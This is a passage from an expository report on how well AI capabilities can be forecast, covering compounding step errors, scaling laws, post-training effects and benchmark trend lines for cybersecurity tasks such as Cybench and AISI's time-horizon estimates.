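Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 19 steps and 10% of the time on one other, its average is about 95%. The formula predicts a 33% success rate on the whole task from that average, but the true rate is 8%. More progress on the 19 easy steps would barely raise it. The task becomes feasible when the model learns the hard step, and if it learns that step suddenly, steady average progress explains little of the jump.

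Errors may also cluster. If a model starts well and stays on track in some runs, but starts badly and never recovers in others, it will complete more tasks than $p^n$ implies. In the extreme case, where every run is either right throughout or wrong throughout, the success rate is $p$ and the sudden rise disappears.

A model's accuracy on each step can also fall as a task goes on. In another version of the adding task, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked for the running total without any reasoning beforehand. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy on each step, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far.

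To find out why, the researchers edited the record of each model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the model did on the hundredth turn. This happened even with models of more than 200 billion parameters, which had almost no trouble with a long record of correct answers. Because one mistake makes the next more likely, the effect matters a great deal on tasks where the model could otherwise have recovered. It makes no difference to the score on tasks where a single error already means failure.

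Qwen3 models trained during post-training to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. A change in training method can apparently eliminate a kind of failure between one model and the next, and a forecaster who had estimated $p$ from the earlier models would not predict the improvement.

### Measuring a task by its length

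Nobody can easily count the steps in a real software project. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a human would need instead. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. Each agent then has a half-life $h$, and its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

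$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

This is $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The half-life is METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord's model also predicts that the 99% horizon is only about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

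An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 0.4% of the time on a task that takes a human eight hours. With a half-life of two hours it would succeed 6% of the time, with four hours 25%, and with eight hours 50%. The agent's horizon grows steadily throughout, but on this one task the agent goes from almost always failing to succeeding half the time in three doublings. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, that would take 21 months. The model can therefore explain a fast rise on one task, but not an overnight one.

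Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

When $\kappa = 1$, this is his original model. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

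With a $\kappa$ of 0.6, the success rate rises much more gradually. On the eight-hour task, the agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds about 9% of the time instead of 0.4%. An agent with a half-life of eight hours still succeeds 50% of the time, so the same three doublings of the half-life multiply the success rate by less than six instead of by more than a hundred. But agents do worse on short tasks than Ord first thought, and predictions about high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the new one but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

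It is doubtful, however, that the hazard falls during a task. Some tasks in a test suite are harder than others of the same length. Even if the hazard is constant within every task, the average success rate falls quickly at short lengths because of the hard tasks, then more slowly at longer lengths, where most of the remaining successes come from easy tasks. The hazard therefore appears to decline. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that for curves of the usual shape, success rates at different lengths cannot rule out a hazard that is constant within each task, or even one that rises.

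Repeated runs can test whether the hazard within each task is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in two runs as it is to complete a comparable two-hour task once. Zhao compared these rates in METR's data. For all five frontier models in METR's older release, two successes on the same task were more common than they could be if the hazard were constant or falling. In the newer release, most of the frontier models showed the same result, but it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human participants.

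This is evidence of a rising hazard only if the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and if a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. METR's data cannot test either assumption. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses using AI assistants for much of the mathematics and then checking their work. The general point about averages matters more here, and it doesn't depend on the new data analysis. The success curve for a whole test suite can be gentle even when the change on each task is steep, and forecasts of a narrow capability concern individual tasks.

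### The dispute over emergence

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps well before they had agents to test. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that are absent in small language models but present in larger ones. One example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, where accuracy rose from under 1% to 8% and then 80% in successively larger versions of the model.

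In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that such jumps can be products of the metric that researchers choose. Addition shows how. A test that demands the exact answer gives no credit for three correct digits out of four. If an answer has four digits and the model gets each one right independently, the three scores correspond to accuracies per digit of under 32%, 53% and 95%. That is still a large improvement, but the ability no longer seems to come from nowhere. (The digits are not really independent, since a mistake in carrying can spoil the next one, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

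Small test sets can create the same illusion. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and on a chart it will then look the same as a model with no ability.

Others replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes. According to a later paper by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Du and colleagues (2024) claim that performance on a task becomes predictable only once a model's pre-training loss falls below a certain threshold. If that is right, forecasters can learn almost nothing about the task from small models whose loss is still above the threshold, however fine the scoring.

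The two positions are partly compatible. The metric argument shows that a score can jump even when the model improves steadily, which could explain the sudden changes on many tasks but not necessarily all of them.

A smoother measure also helps little when only complete success matters. Examiners can give partial credit for addition, but an attacker with nine-tenths of an exploit cannot break into anything. Forecasters can use such a measure only if someone knows how to predict complete successes from it. Anthropic's five-level scale for crashes was one, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from Opus 4.6's many minor crashes that Mythos Preview would reach the highest level ten times.

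### From likelihood to accuracy on a multiple-choice test

Performance on multiple-choice questions is harder to predict than training loss, even though each question has only one step and a short list of possible answers. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation of a score from start to finish to find where predictability is lost.

The calculation begins with the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that text following the question. Training loss is the same kind of quantity, but averaged over a large body of text instead of calculated for one question. Taking the exponential of the log-likelihood gives the probability itself, which is usually small because the model could continue the text in many other ways.

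Next, the calculation ignores everything except the answers on offer and works out what share of their combined probability belongs to the right one:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right answer})}{\sum_i P(\text{answer } i)}.$$

Finally, the test records the answer with the largest share as the model's choice. Accuracy on the question is 1 if that choice is right and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.04 and the three wrong answers 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The right answer has half of the total, so the model picks it. A larger model raises the right answer to 0.06, but it also raises one wrong answer to 0.09 and gives the others 0.02 and 0.01. The right answer's share falls to a third, and the larger model gets the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. A forecaster who had predicted the rise from 0.04 to 0.06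 exactly would still have been wrong about the score.

To measure how often this effect weakens the relationship between performance and computing power, the researchers tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score at each stage of the calculation tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-likelihood of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. Taking the exponential didn't change this, because it leaves the models in the same order. Once the calculation included the wrong answers, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the final step to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

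Fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong answers don't necessarily cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong answer is more probable than the right one. The average probability of wrong answers is therefore not enough to predict how many questions the model will get right. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong answer on each question. The researchers found some reason to think this might be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

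Smoother scoring didn't solve the problem either. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the share of probability the model gives each answer and the correct result, so it gives credit for being nearly right. It tracked computing power little or no better than the right answer's share did, because it also depends on the wrong answers. This limits the 2023 argument about metrics, since a smooth metric can make a jump look gradual and still be difficult to predict.

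Competition from wrong answers may also help explain why some scores don't rise. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average loss can improve smoothly while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. The formula $p^n$ can't produce a decline while $p$ keeps rising, but a score can fall if a wrong answer gains probability faster than the right one.

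The evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues has limits. They measured correlations with computing power but did not test a forecast, and some of the correlation lost at the last stage is inevitable when a score can only be 0 or 1. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. The study also did not include agents, which choose their own actions and have no fixed list of wrong answers. An agent can still fail because it favors a wrong option, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have done when it concentrated on two Firefox flaws that it could not exploit. But to predict such a failure, a forecaster would first have to guess which wrong options the agent will come up with.

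## Experiments that predict large models from small ones

Developers and academic researchers have also tried to forecast task scores by fitting curves to the scores of small models, as they do for training loss. The published forecasts range from nearly exact to badly wrong, and the accurate ones are mostly for tasks that small models could already do to some extent.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two of the best-known forecasts. One concerned the model's loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula

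$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. The company made its prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss landed very close to the curve.

The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law:

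$$-\text{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}.$$

Suppose the left-hand side is 3 for the largest trial model and falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in computing power. The typical pass rate then rises from 5% to about 36% after a thousandfold increase, which was roughly the gap between OpenAI's largest trial model and the model it was predicting.

OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

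The 15 missing problems are the most relevant to concerns about new capabilities. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula works only if every trial model solves every problem at least once. If a small model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The method can therefore forecast how much a model will improve at tasks that small models occasionally solve, but not when a model will first solve a task that small models always fail. Claude Opus 4.6 never reached the top level of Anthropic's crash scale, so the formula could not have used its score at that level.

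OpenAI also described a task on which extending the curve would have failed completely. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $50 gains $4 on average, so it is worth taking even if the bettor ends up losing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model can get all of those right by looking only at the outcome. It is then asked about a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds.

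Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would therefore have given the wrong direction of change. OpenAI took this as a sign that some capabilities remain hard to predict. It planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

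Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a forecast for ARC Challenge, the set of science questions that Schaeffer and colleagues also studied. Meta split the problem into two steps. It first related computing power to the log-likelihood of the right answer, using trial models of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training computation). It then related that likelihood to accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

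$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the right answer. When $L$ is high, the model is guessing. As $L$ falls past $L_0$, accuracy climbs quickly, and then it levels off near 100%. The finished model used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

Meta describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude. That is a fair description of the first step, since the largest trial run used about 3,800 times less computing power than the final one. But for the second step Meta also used its Llama 2 models, the largest of which had taken about one-fiftieth of Llama 3's computing power, so it already knew much of the curve relating likelihood to accuracy. A developer has this advantage only on tasks that its previous generation of models can partly do.

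ARC Challenge was also an easy benchmark to forecast. The largest Llama 3 model scored 96.9% on it after post-training, so the model was probably on the flat part of the curve, where even a poor estimate of the loss gives a good estimate of the score. As an illustration, suppose a test with four options follows the curve above with $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.25$, $k = -10$ and $L_0 = 0.9$. If a forecaster expects a loss of 1.00 and the model reaches 0.95, the forecast is 45% and the true accuracy is 53%. With the same error in loss, if the forecaster expects 0.55 and the model reaches 0.50, the forecast is 98% and the true accuracy is 99%. Meta showed its forecasting result only for ARC Challenge.

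### Averages and single tasks

Academic researchers have tested such forecasts on more tasks, though with much smaller models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They could predict loss from experiments that used 300 times less computing power than the target model. To predict task performance, they needed larger experiments, which used only 20 times less, but they predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one percentage point.

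Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by ten points or more. The average therefore left out every task on which small models showed little sign of ability. They also warn that errors on single tasks can be difficult to predict.

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) compared forecasts of overall benchmark scores with forecasts for individual tasks. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power, his forecasts missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. If a forecast of 50% misses by 18 points, the actual score is 32% or 68%. Forecasts of the overall score are more accurate because overestimates on some tasks partly cancel underestimates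 on others. A tenfold increase is also small compared with the extrapolations made for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

Single tasks are not hopeless, however. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast eight tasks for models of 7 and 13 billion. All 16 together took about 1% of the computing power of the two targets. Their method resembled Meta's, but for the first step they used the model's size $N$ and the amount of training data $D$ separately:

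$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

This matters because developers now often train fairly small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more data than would be ideal for their size. Two models trained with the same computing power can therefore differ in loss.

The average error was about 4 points, and on four of the tasks it was under 2 points for both models. When the researchers skipped the intermediate loss and predicted accuracy directly from size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points.

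The worst result was on ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta's forecast had done well. The predicted accuracy was off by about 17% of the true value for both models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error fell to 1.4% when the researchers replaced the loss on the task's own answers with the loss on ordinary web text. But that change worsened the forecasts for MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Forecasters who don't yet have the large model's score can't simply pick whichever loss predicts it best.

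Bhagia and colleagues found that forecast errors were larger on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated more between checkpoints near the end of training (a correlation of 0.82). A developer could check for this warning sign before relying on a forecast.

The format of a test also affects whether small models' scores can predict those of larger models. The researchers had the models rate each full answer separately, because models can't reliably use lettered options (A, B, C or D) until they have several billion parameters. With lettered options, the small models would have been guessing on the same questions, so their scores would not have helped predict the larger models' scores.

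### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Gadre and colleagues published their results for all 46 tasks, including the 29 that they had left out of the average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to these data and looked at each task separately. On only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, did performance improve smoothly along a straight line once they had transformed the loss in a suitable way. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

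- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Non-monotonic: the score changes direction, for example falling at first and then rising.
- Noisy: the score follows a trend, but individual models scatter widely around it.
- Trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays low and then rises steeply, along an S-shaped curve.

These patterns cause different problems for forecasters. Noise makes predictions less precise, but forecasters can reduce the noise by using more models or a larger test. A breakthrough follows a regular curve, but nobody can tell from the flat part where the steep part will begin. On a non-monotonic task, a forecaster may have good data and a close fit and still be wrong about whether performance will rise or fall, as with Hindsight Neglect.

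Even a predictable trend can depend on choices that seem unimportant, such as which text researchers use as validation data, the common text on which they measure each model's loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. They tested both groups on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. When they measured loss on C4, the relationship between loss and HellaSwag score was the same for both groups. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better on HellaSwag at any given loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code, which lowers a model's loss on code without teaching it much about everyday scenes.

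On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, changing the data used to measure loss reversed the ranking of RedPajama and C4 as training data. RedPajama looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4, and C4 looked better when they measured it on code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

The researchers also compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had used some of the same training data and ten of the same tasks. The trends clearly differed on three of these tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA was non-monotonic in Gadre's data but followed a clean line in Magnusson's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's data, apparently because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise. The two projects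 had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of worked examples, and a different number of answer options for CommonsenseQA. The researchers excluded another test, Social IQa, from their analysis because a software error in one version had marked wrong answers as right.

The 39% figure applies only to the tasks and methods in this study, and the share could be higher or lower for frontier models. Lourie and colleagues caution that their data come from two projects that may share unknown biases, and that better techniques may overcome the problems they found. They also counted a task as predictable only if it fitted one family of curves. None of Gadre's models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and many of the tasks may have been too hard for them. The study does show that irregular curves are common on widely used benchmarks, so a developer needs evidence that a particular task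 scales predictably before relying on a forecast.

### Forecasts that use other evidence

Several groups have tried to predict better by using more information than the average loss. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto use the benchmark scores of about a hundred public models instead of training new ones. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical technique called principal component analysis can condense the scores into a few numbers that represent general ability. They then relate these numbers to performance on the task they want to forecast. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the three researchers showed that this makes reasoning and agent performance predictable as well.

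This approach is attractive for cybersecurity because it can include models from many developers and tasks that require long sequences of actions. But it predicts how well a model of a given general ability will do at a task, so the forecaster still has to estimate the next model's general ability. It also assumes that the relation between general ability and task performance stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was specially trained, did much better on ExploitGym than the general model GPT-5.5. A relation fitted to ordinary models would have missed most of that difference, unless the extra training also greatly raised the model's general ability.

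Snell and colleagues address the problem that small models may show no ability at all. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), they train small models further on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in weaker models, than it otherwise would. They repeat this with less and less extra data and track how the loss at which the ability appears changes. They then extrapolate to almost no extra data to estimate the loss at which a model without the extra training will begin to succeed.

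The estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true point on all four tasks, which covered school mathematics, academic subjects, common sense and grammar. (A nat is a unit of loss. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 10% in the probability that a model typically gives to the next piece of text.) This is the most direct answer so far to the gap in OpenAI's method, but it predicts only a short way ahead. In some cases the researchers could tell whether a model with up to four times the computing power would have the ability, whereas the final Llama 3 run used almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2 model. The method also requires good training examples, which a developer may not have for an ability that nobody has thought of.

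In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues forecast what an existing model will do when far more people use it. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand, but it will appear about a hundred times in a hundred million answers. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it triggers the behaviour, even when that probability is too low for the behaviour to show up in a few attempts. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, and by extending that pattern they could predict what would happen with up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

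The forecast holds only if future queries resemble the tested ones. Developers can build test sets from past use or a small trial release, and the researchers suggest updating the forecast while the model is in use. But someone who wants a model to help with an attack will keep rewriting the request until it works, and past queries from ordinary users don't predict those rewritten requests well.

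Instead of choosing a formula, Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to make the forecasts, using 144 training runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The network predicts a model's accuracy on a task for the rest of a training run, based on its accuracy during the first 20% and the probabilities it assigns to individual pieces of text. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. The network also worked on larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters.

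The error again varied widely around the average, at 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ, where a more flexible conventional formula did slightly better. The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true value 77.6% of the time, so they give a fair idea of how far to trust each forecast. Its main limitation for planning is that it needs the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, and by then the developer has committed to the model's design and most of its data. The researchers tested only tasks in which the model picks from fixed options, and they note that results may differ on tasks in which it generates its own text.

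*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also extrapolates within a training run. For OLMo-3-7B on ARC Challenge, the typical error was 13 points for a curve based on average loss, 7 for an S-shaped curve based on the number of training steps, and 2 for a curve based on a different measure of the model's predictions. Both papers suggest that averaging the loss discards information useful for forecasting, although in Hu's experiments most of the improvement came from using how accuracy had already changed on the task.

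Predictions from small models may fail partly because small models are much more sensitive than large ones to hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied these settings. With 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. A law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Only about 8% of combinations came close to the best result for the smallest models, compared with 28% for models with 134 million parameters.

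This could explain some of the irregular curves in the earlier study. Gadre and colleagues searched 435 configurations, but they did not repeat the search when they changed the training data or trained for longer. Better tuning still won't make forecasts reliable for much larger models, though. In the 2026 experiments, laws fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters predicted loss well for a model about eight times larger. When the researchers extended independently fitted laws much further, small differences between the laws grew until their forecasts disagreed widely. The researchers recommend using small models to compare two designs, and they say explicitly that they do not offer a way to predict capabilities.

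### How post-training weakens these forecasts

Most of these methods rely on a stable link between a model's pre-training and its abilities. Lourie and colleagues state the assumption that models with the same pre-training data and the same pre-training loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or design. The link no longer holds if the data change. Post-training introduces new data and usually a new objective, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving a problem rather than predicting text. Two copies of a model with the same pre-training loss can therefore have very different abilities after post-training.

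A forecast from pre-training alone would have covered most of GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI found in 2023 that the model's performance on exams came mainly from pre-training, and that it did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. A year later, Meta reported strong improvements in coding and reasoning from post-training, which has come to matter more since then. For example, the Qwen3 models that learned to reason at length stopped compounding their own earlier mistakes. A forecast from pre-training alone now probably leaves out much of what makes a 2026 model good at exploiting software.

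Reinforcement learning has regularities of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on experiments and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the ceiling that the success rate approaches with training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and $B = 1$, it reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, about 47% with twice as much computing power and 52% with four times as much.

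In their largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first half of 100,000 hours of training, and the second half followed it closely. A developer could use this to decide whether to continue a run. But the curve applies only to problems of the same kind as those in training, and to one model and one training method. Different methods had different ceilings, so a method that is ahead early may finish behind. A developer who changes the method has to fit the curve again. The prediction also covered only a doubling of computing power, which is much less than the increase from one generation of models to the next.

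A developer cannot safely assume that extra training will help a large model as much as it helps a small one. Meta added the training problems from two mathematics benchmarks to the last part of Llama 3's pre-training. Scores on new problems from the same benchmarks rose by 24.0% and 6.4% for the model with 8 billion parameters, but barely changed for the one with 405 billion. Meta concluded that the large model already reasoned well enough without such examples. With a harder skill, extra training could instead help only the large model, if the small one is too weak to learn from it.

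The hardest part to forecast is transfer, the effect that training in one domain has on another. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a forecast of those skills would need a rule that converts a gain in programming into a gain in exploit development. No such rule seems to exist. A simple candidate would be a constant ratio,

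$$\Delta_{\text{exploits}} = \tau \times \Delta_{\text{code}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the improvement in a score and $\tau$ stays the same from one model to the next.

Even two closely related skills, triggering a flaw and exploiting it, don't show such a constant. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, scores on CyberGym and ExploitGym both rose by about 16 percentage points. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber, the CyberGym score rose by 3.8 points and the ExploitGym score by 13.6. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploitation but worse at searching a whole codebase.

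These comparisons are rough, because the models started from different scores and had different training. The next model will differ in both ways too, so there is little reason to expect a constant ratio. A developer could test the idea properly by taking several models of different sizes, giving each the same reinforcement learning on ordinary programming, and measuring exploit development before and after. If the gain changed smoothly with size, that would be a first step towards a law for transfer. Some of the models would still have to be able to write exploits at least occasionally, or the developer would face the same difficulty as OpenAI did with its 15 hardest programming problems.

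## Trend lines across released models

Forecasters can also fit a trend line to released models, using only their release dates and benchmark scores. These models have already been through post-training, so the trend includes what post-training has contributed so far, most of which a forecast from small models leaves out. Outsiders can use this method too, because release dates and scores are usually public, while developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

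The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit, and forecasters usually describe its growth with an exponential curve,

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d},$$

where $H_0$ is the length at the start, $t$ the time since then and $d$ the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, which a forecaster can fit to past models and extend.

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so forecasters fit an S-shaped curve to the scores. In the usual version, the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) grow by the same factor every year. If a score rises from 20% to 50% in one year, the odds quadruple from 1:4 to 1:1. If they keep quadrupling, the score reaches 80% a year later and 94% the year after that.

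Extending either curve assumes that the factors that drove past progress, including money, chips and new training methods, will keep having the same combined effect. The only way to check how reliable that assumption is for a narrow capability is to compare old forecasts with later results.

### A forecast from February 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes dated forecasts for three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real bugs in open-source software. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from security competitions, and RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning.

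The researchers first drew a line through the Elo ratings of the best models at each release date, since these ratings had risen in nearly a straight line over time. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into a benchmark score. Using ratings as an intermediate step helps because almost every leading model has one, while few models have a score on any particular agent benchmark.

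The researchers tested six variants of the method on 38 older models and six other benchmarks, fitting the curves to earlier releases and predicting later ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points for the variant that used Elo ratings and 12.5 points for a curve that predicted scores directly from release dates. But some of the periods they predicted were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how well the method works a year ahead.

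The researchers made two forecasts for each of the first two benchmarks, one using their own simple harness and one using the best public harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled between the two, from about 33% in the simple harness to 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026, they forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% in the simple harness and 87% in the best public one, and scores on Cybench of 55% and 66%.

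The higher SWE-bench forecast was slightly too high. According to Chris Meserole's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), the leading models of early 2026 all scored around 80%. On the usual S-shaped curve, a score that rises from 60% to 87% in a year passes 80% after about eight months, so the models were roughly four months behind the forecast. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93% in April, close to the forecast of 90% for March.

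Progress on Cybench was much faster than forecast. The researchers' best guess was that models would reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Mythos Preview solved every task in April 2026, eight months before the best guess and at the early edge of the interval. If an earlier model had already passed 90%, the forecast was even further off.

The same method therefore produced a forecast that was about four months too early on one benchmark and one that was at least eight months too late on the other. The paper suggests two reasons for the Cybench error. Few people had yet tried to build a good harness for Cybench, so the best public scores probably understated what the models of early 2025 could do. Almost all the data also came from models built before developers began training models to reason at length, and the researchers warned that this might make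 their forecasts too conservative.

The same warning applied to SWE-bench, but it proved unnecessary there. Longer reasoning may help more with security puzzles than with ordinary bug fixing, or some of the SWE-bench problems may have been faulty. The fitted curve assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, but Epoch AI points out that errors in a benchmark can make its highest scores impossible to reach.

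The researchers calculated the 95% intervals by refitting the curves 10,000 times to random samples of their data. The intervals therefore measure how much a forecast depends on which models happen to be in the data, but not how likely progress is to speed up. Even without allowing for a speed-up, the interval for the date when models would match human experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for most planning.

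### Doubling times for security tasks

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its security tasks take human experts and how often models complete them. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, for example on a website or on a compiled program that the model must reverse-engineer. The experts' times were measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated by experts for the rest.

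A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gave the same rate for some areas of performance. By February 2026 the institute had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision has a large effect on forecasts:

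| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Growth in two years | 8 times | about 34 times |
| Time for a one-hour horizon to reach eight hours | 24 months | 14 months |

A government planning for models able to do hacking work that takes a person a full working day would have had ten months less to prepare under the later estimate than under the earlier one.

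Then, in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did far better than either trend implied. AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model, and found that the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. This was a reasonable check on the past data, but like the intervals for Cybench, it did not account for the possibility that the trend would speed up.

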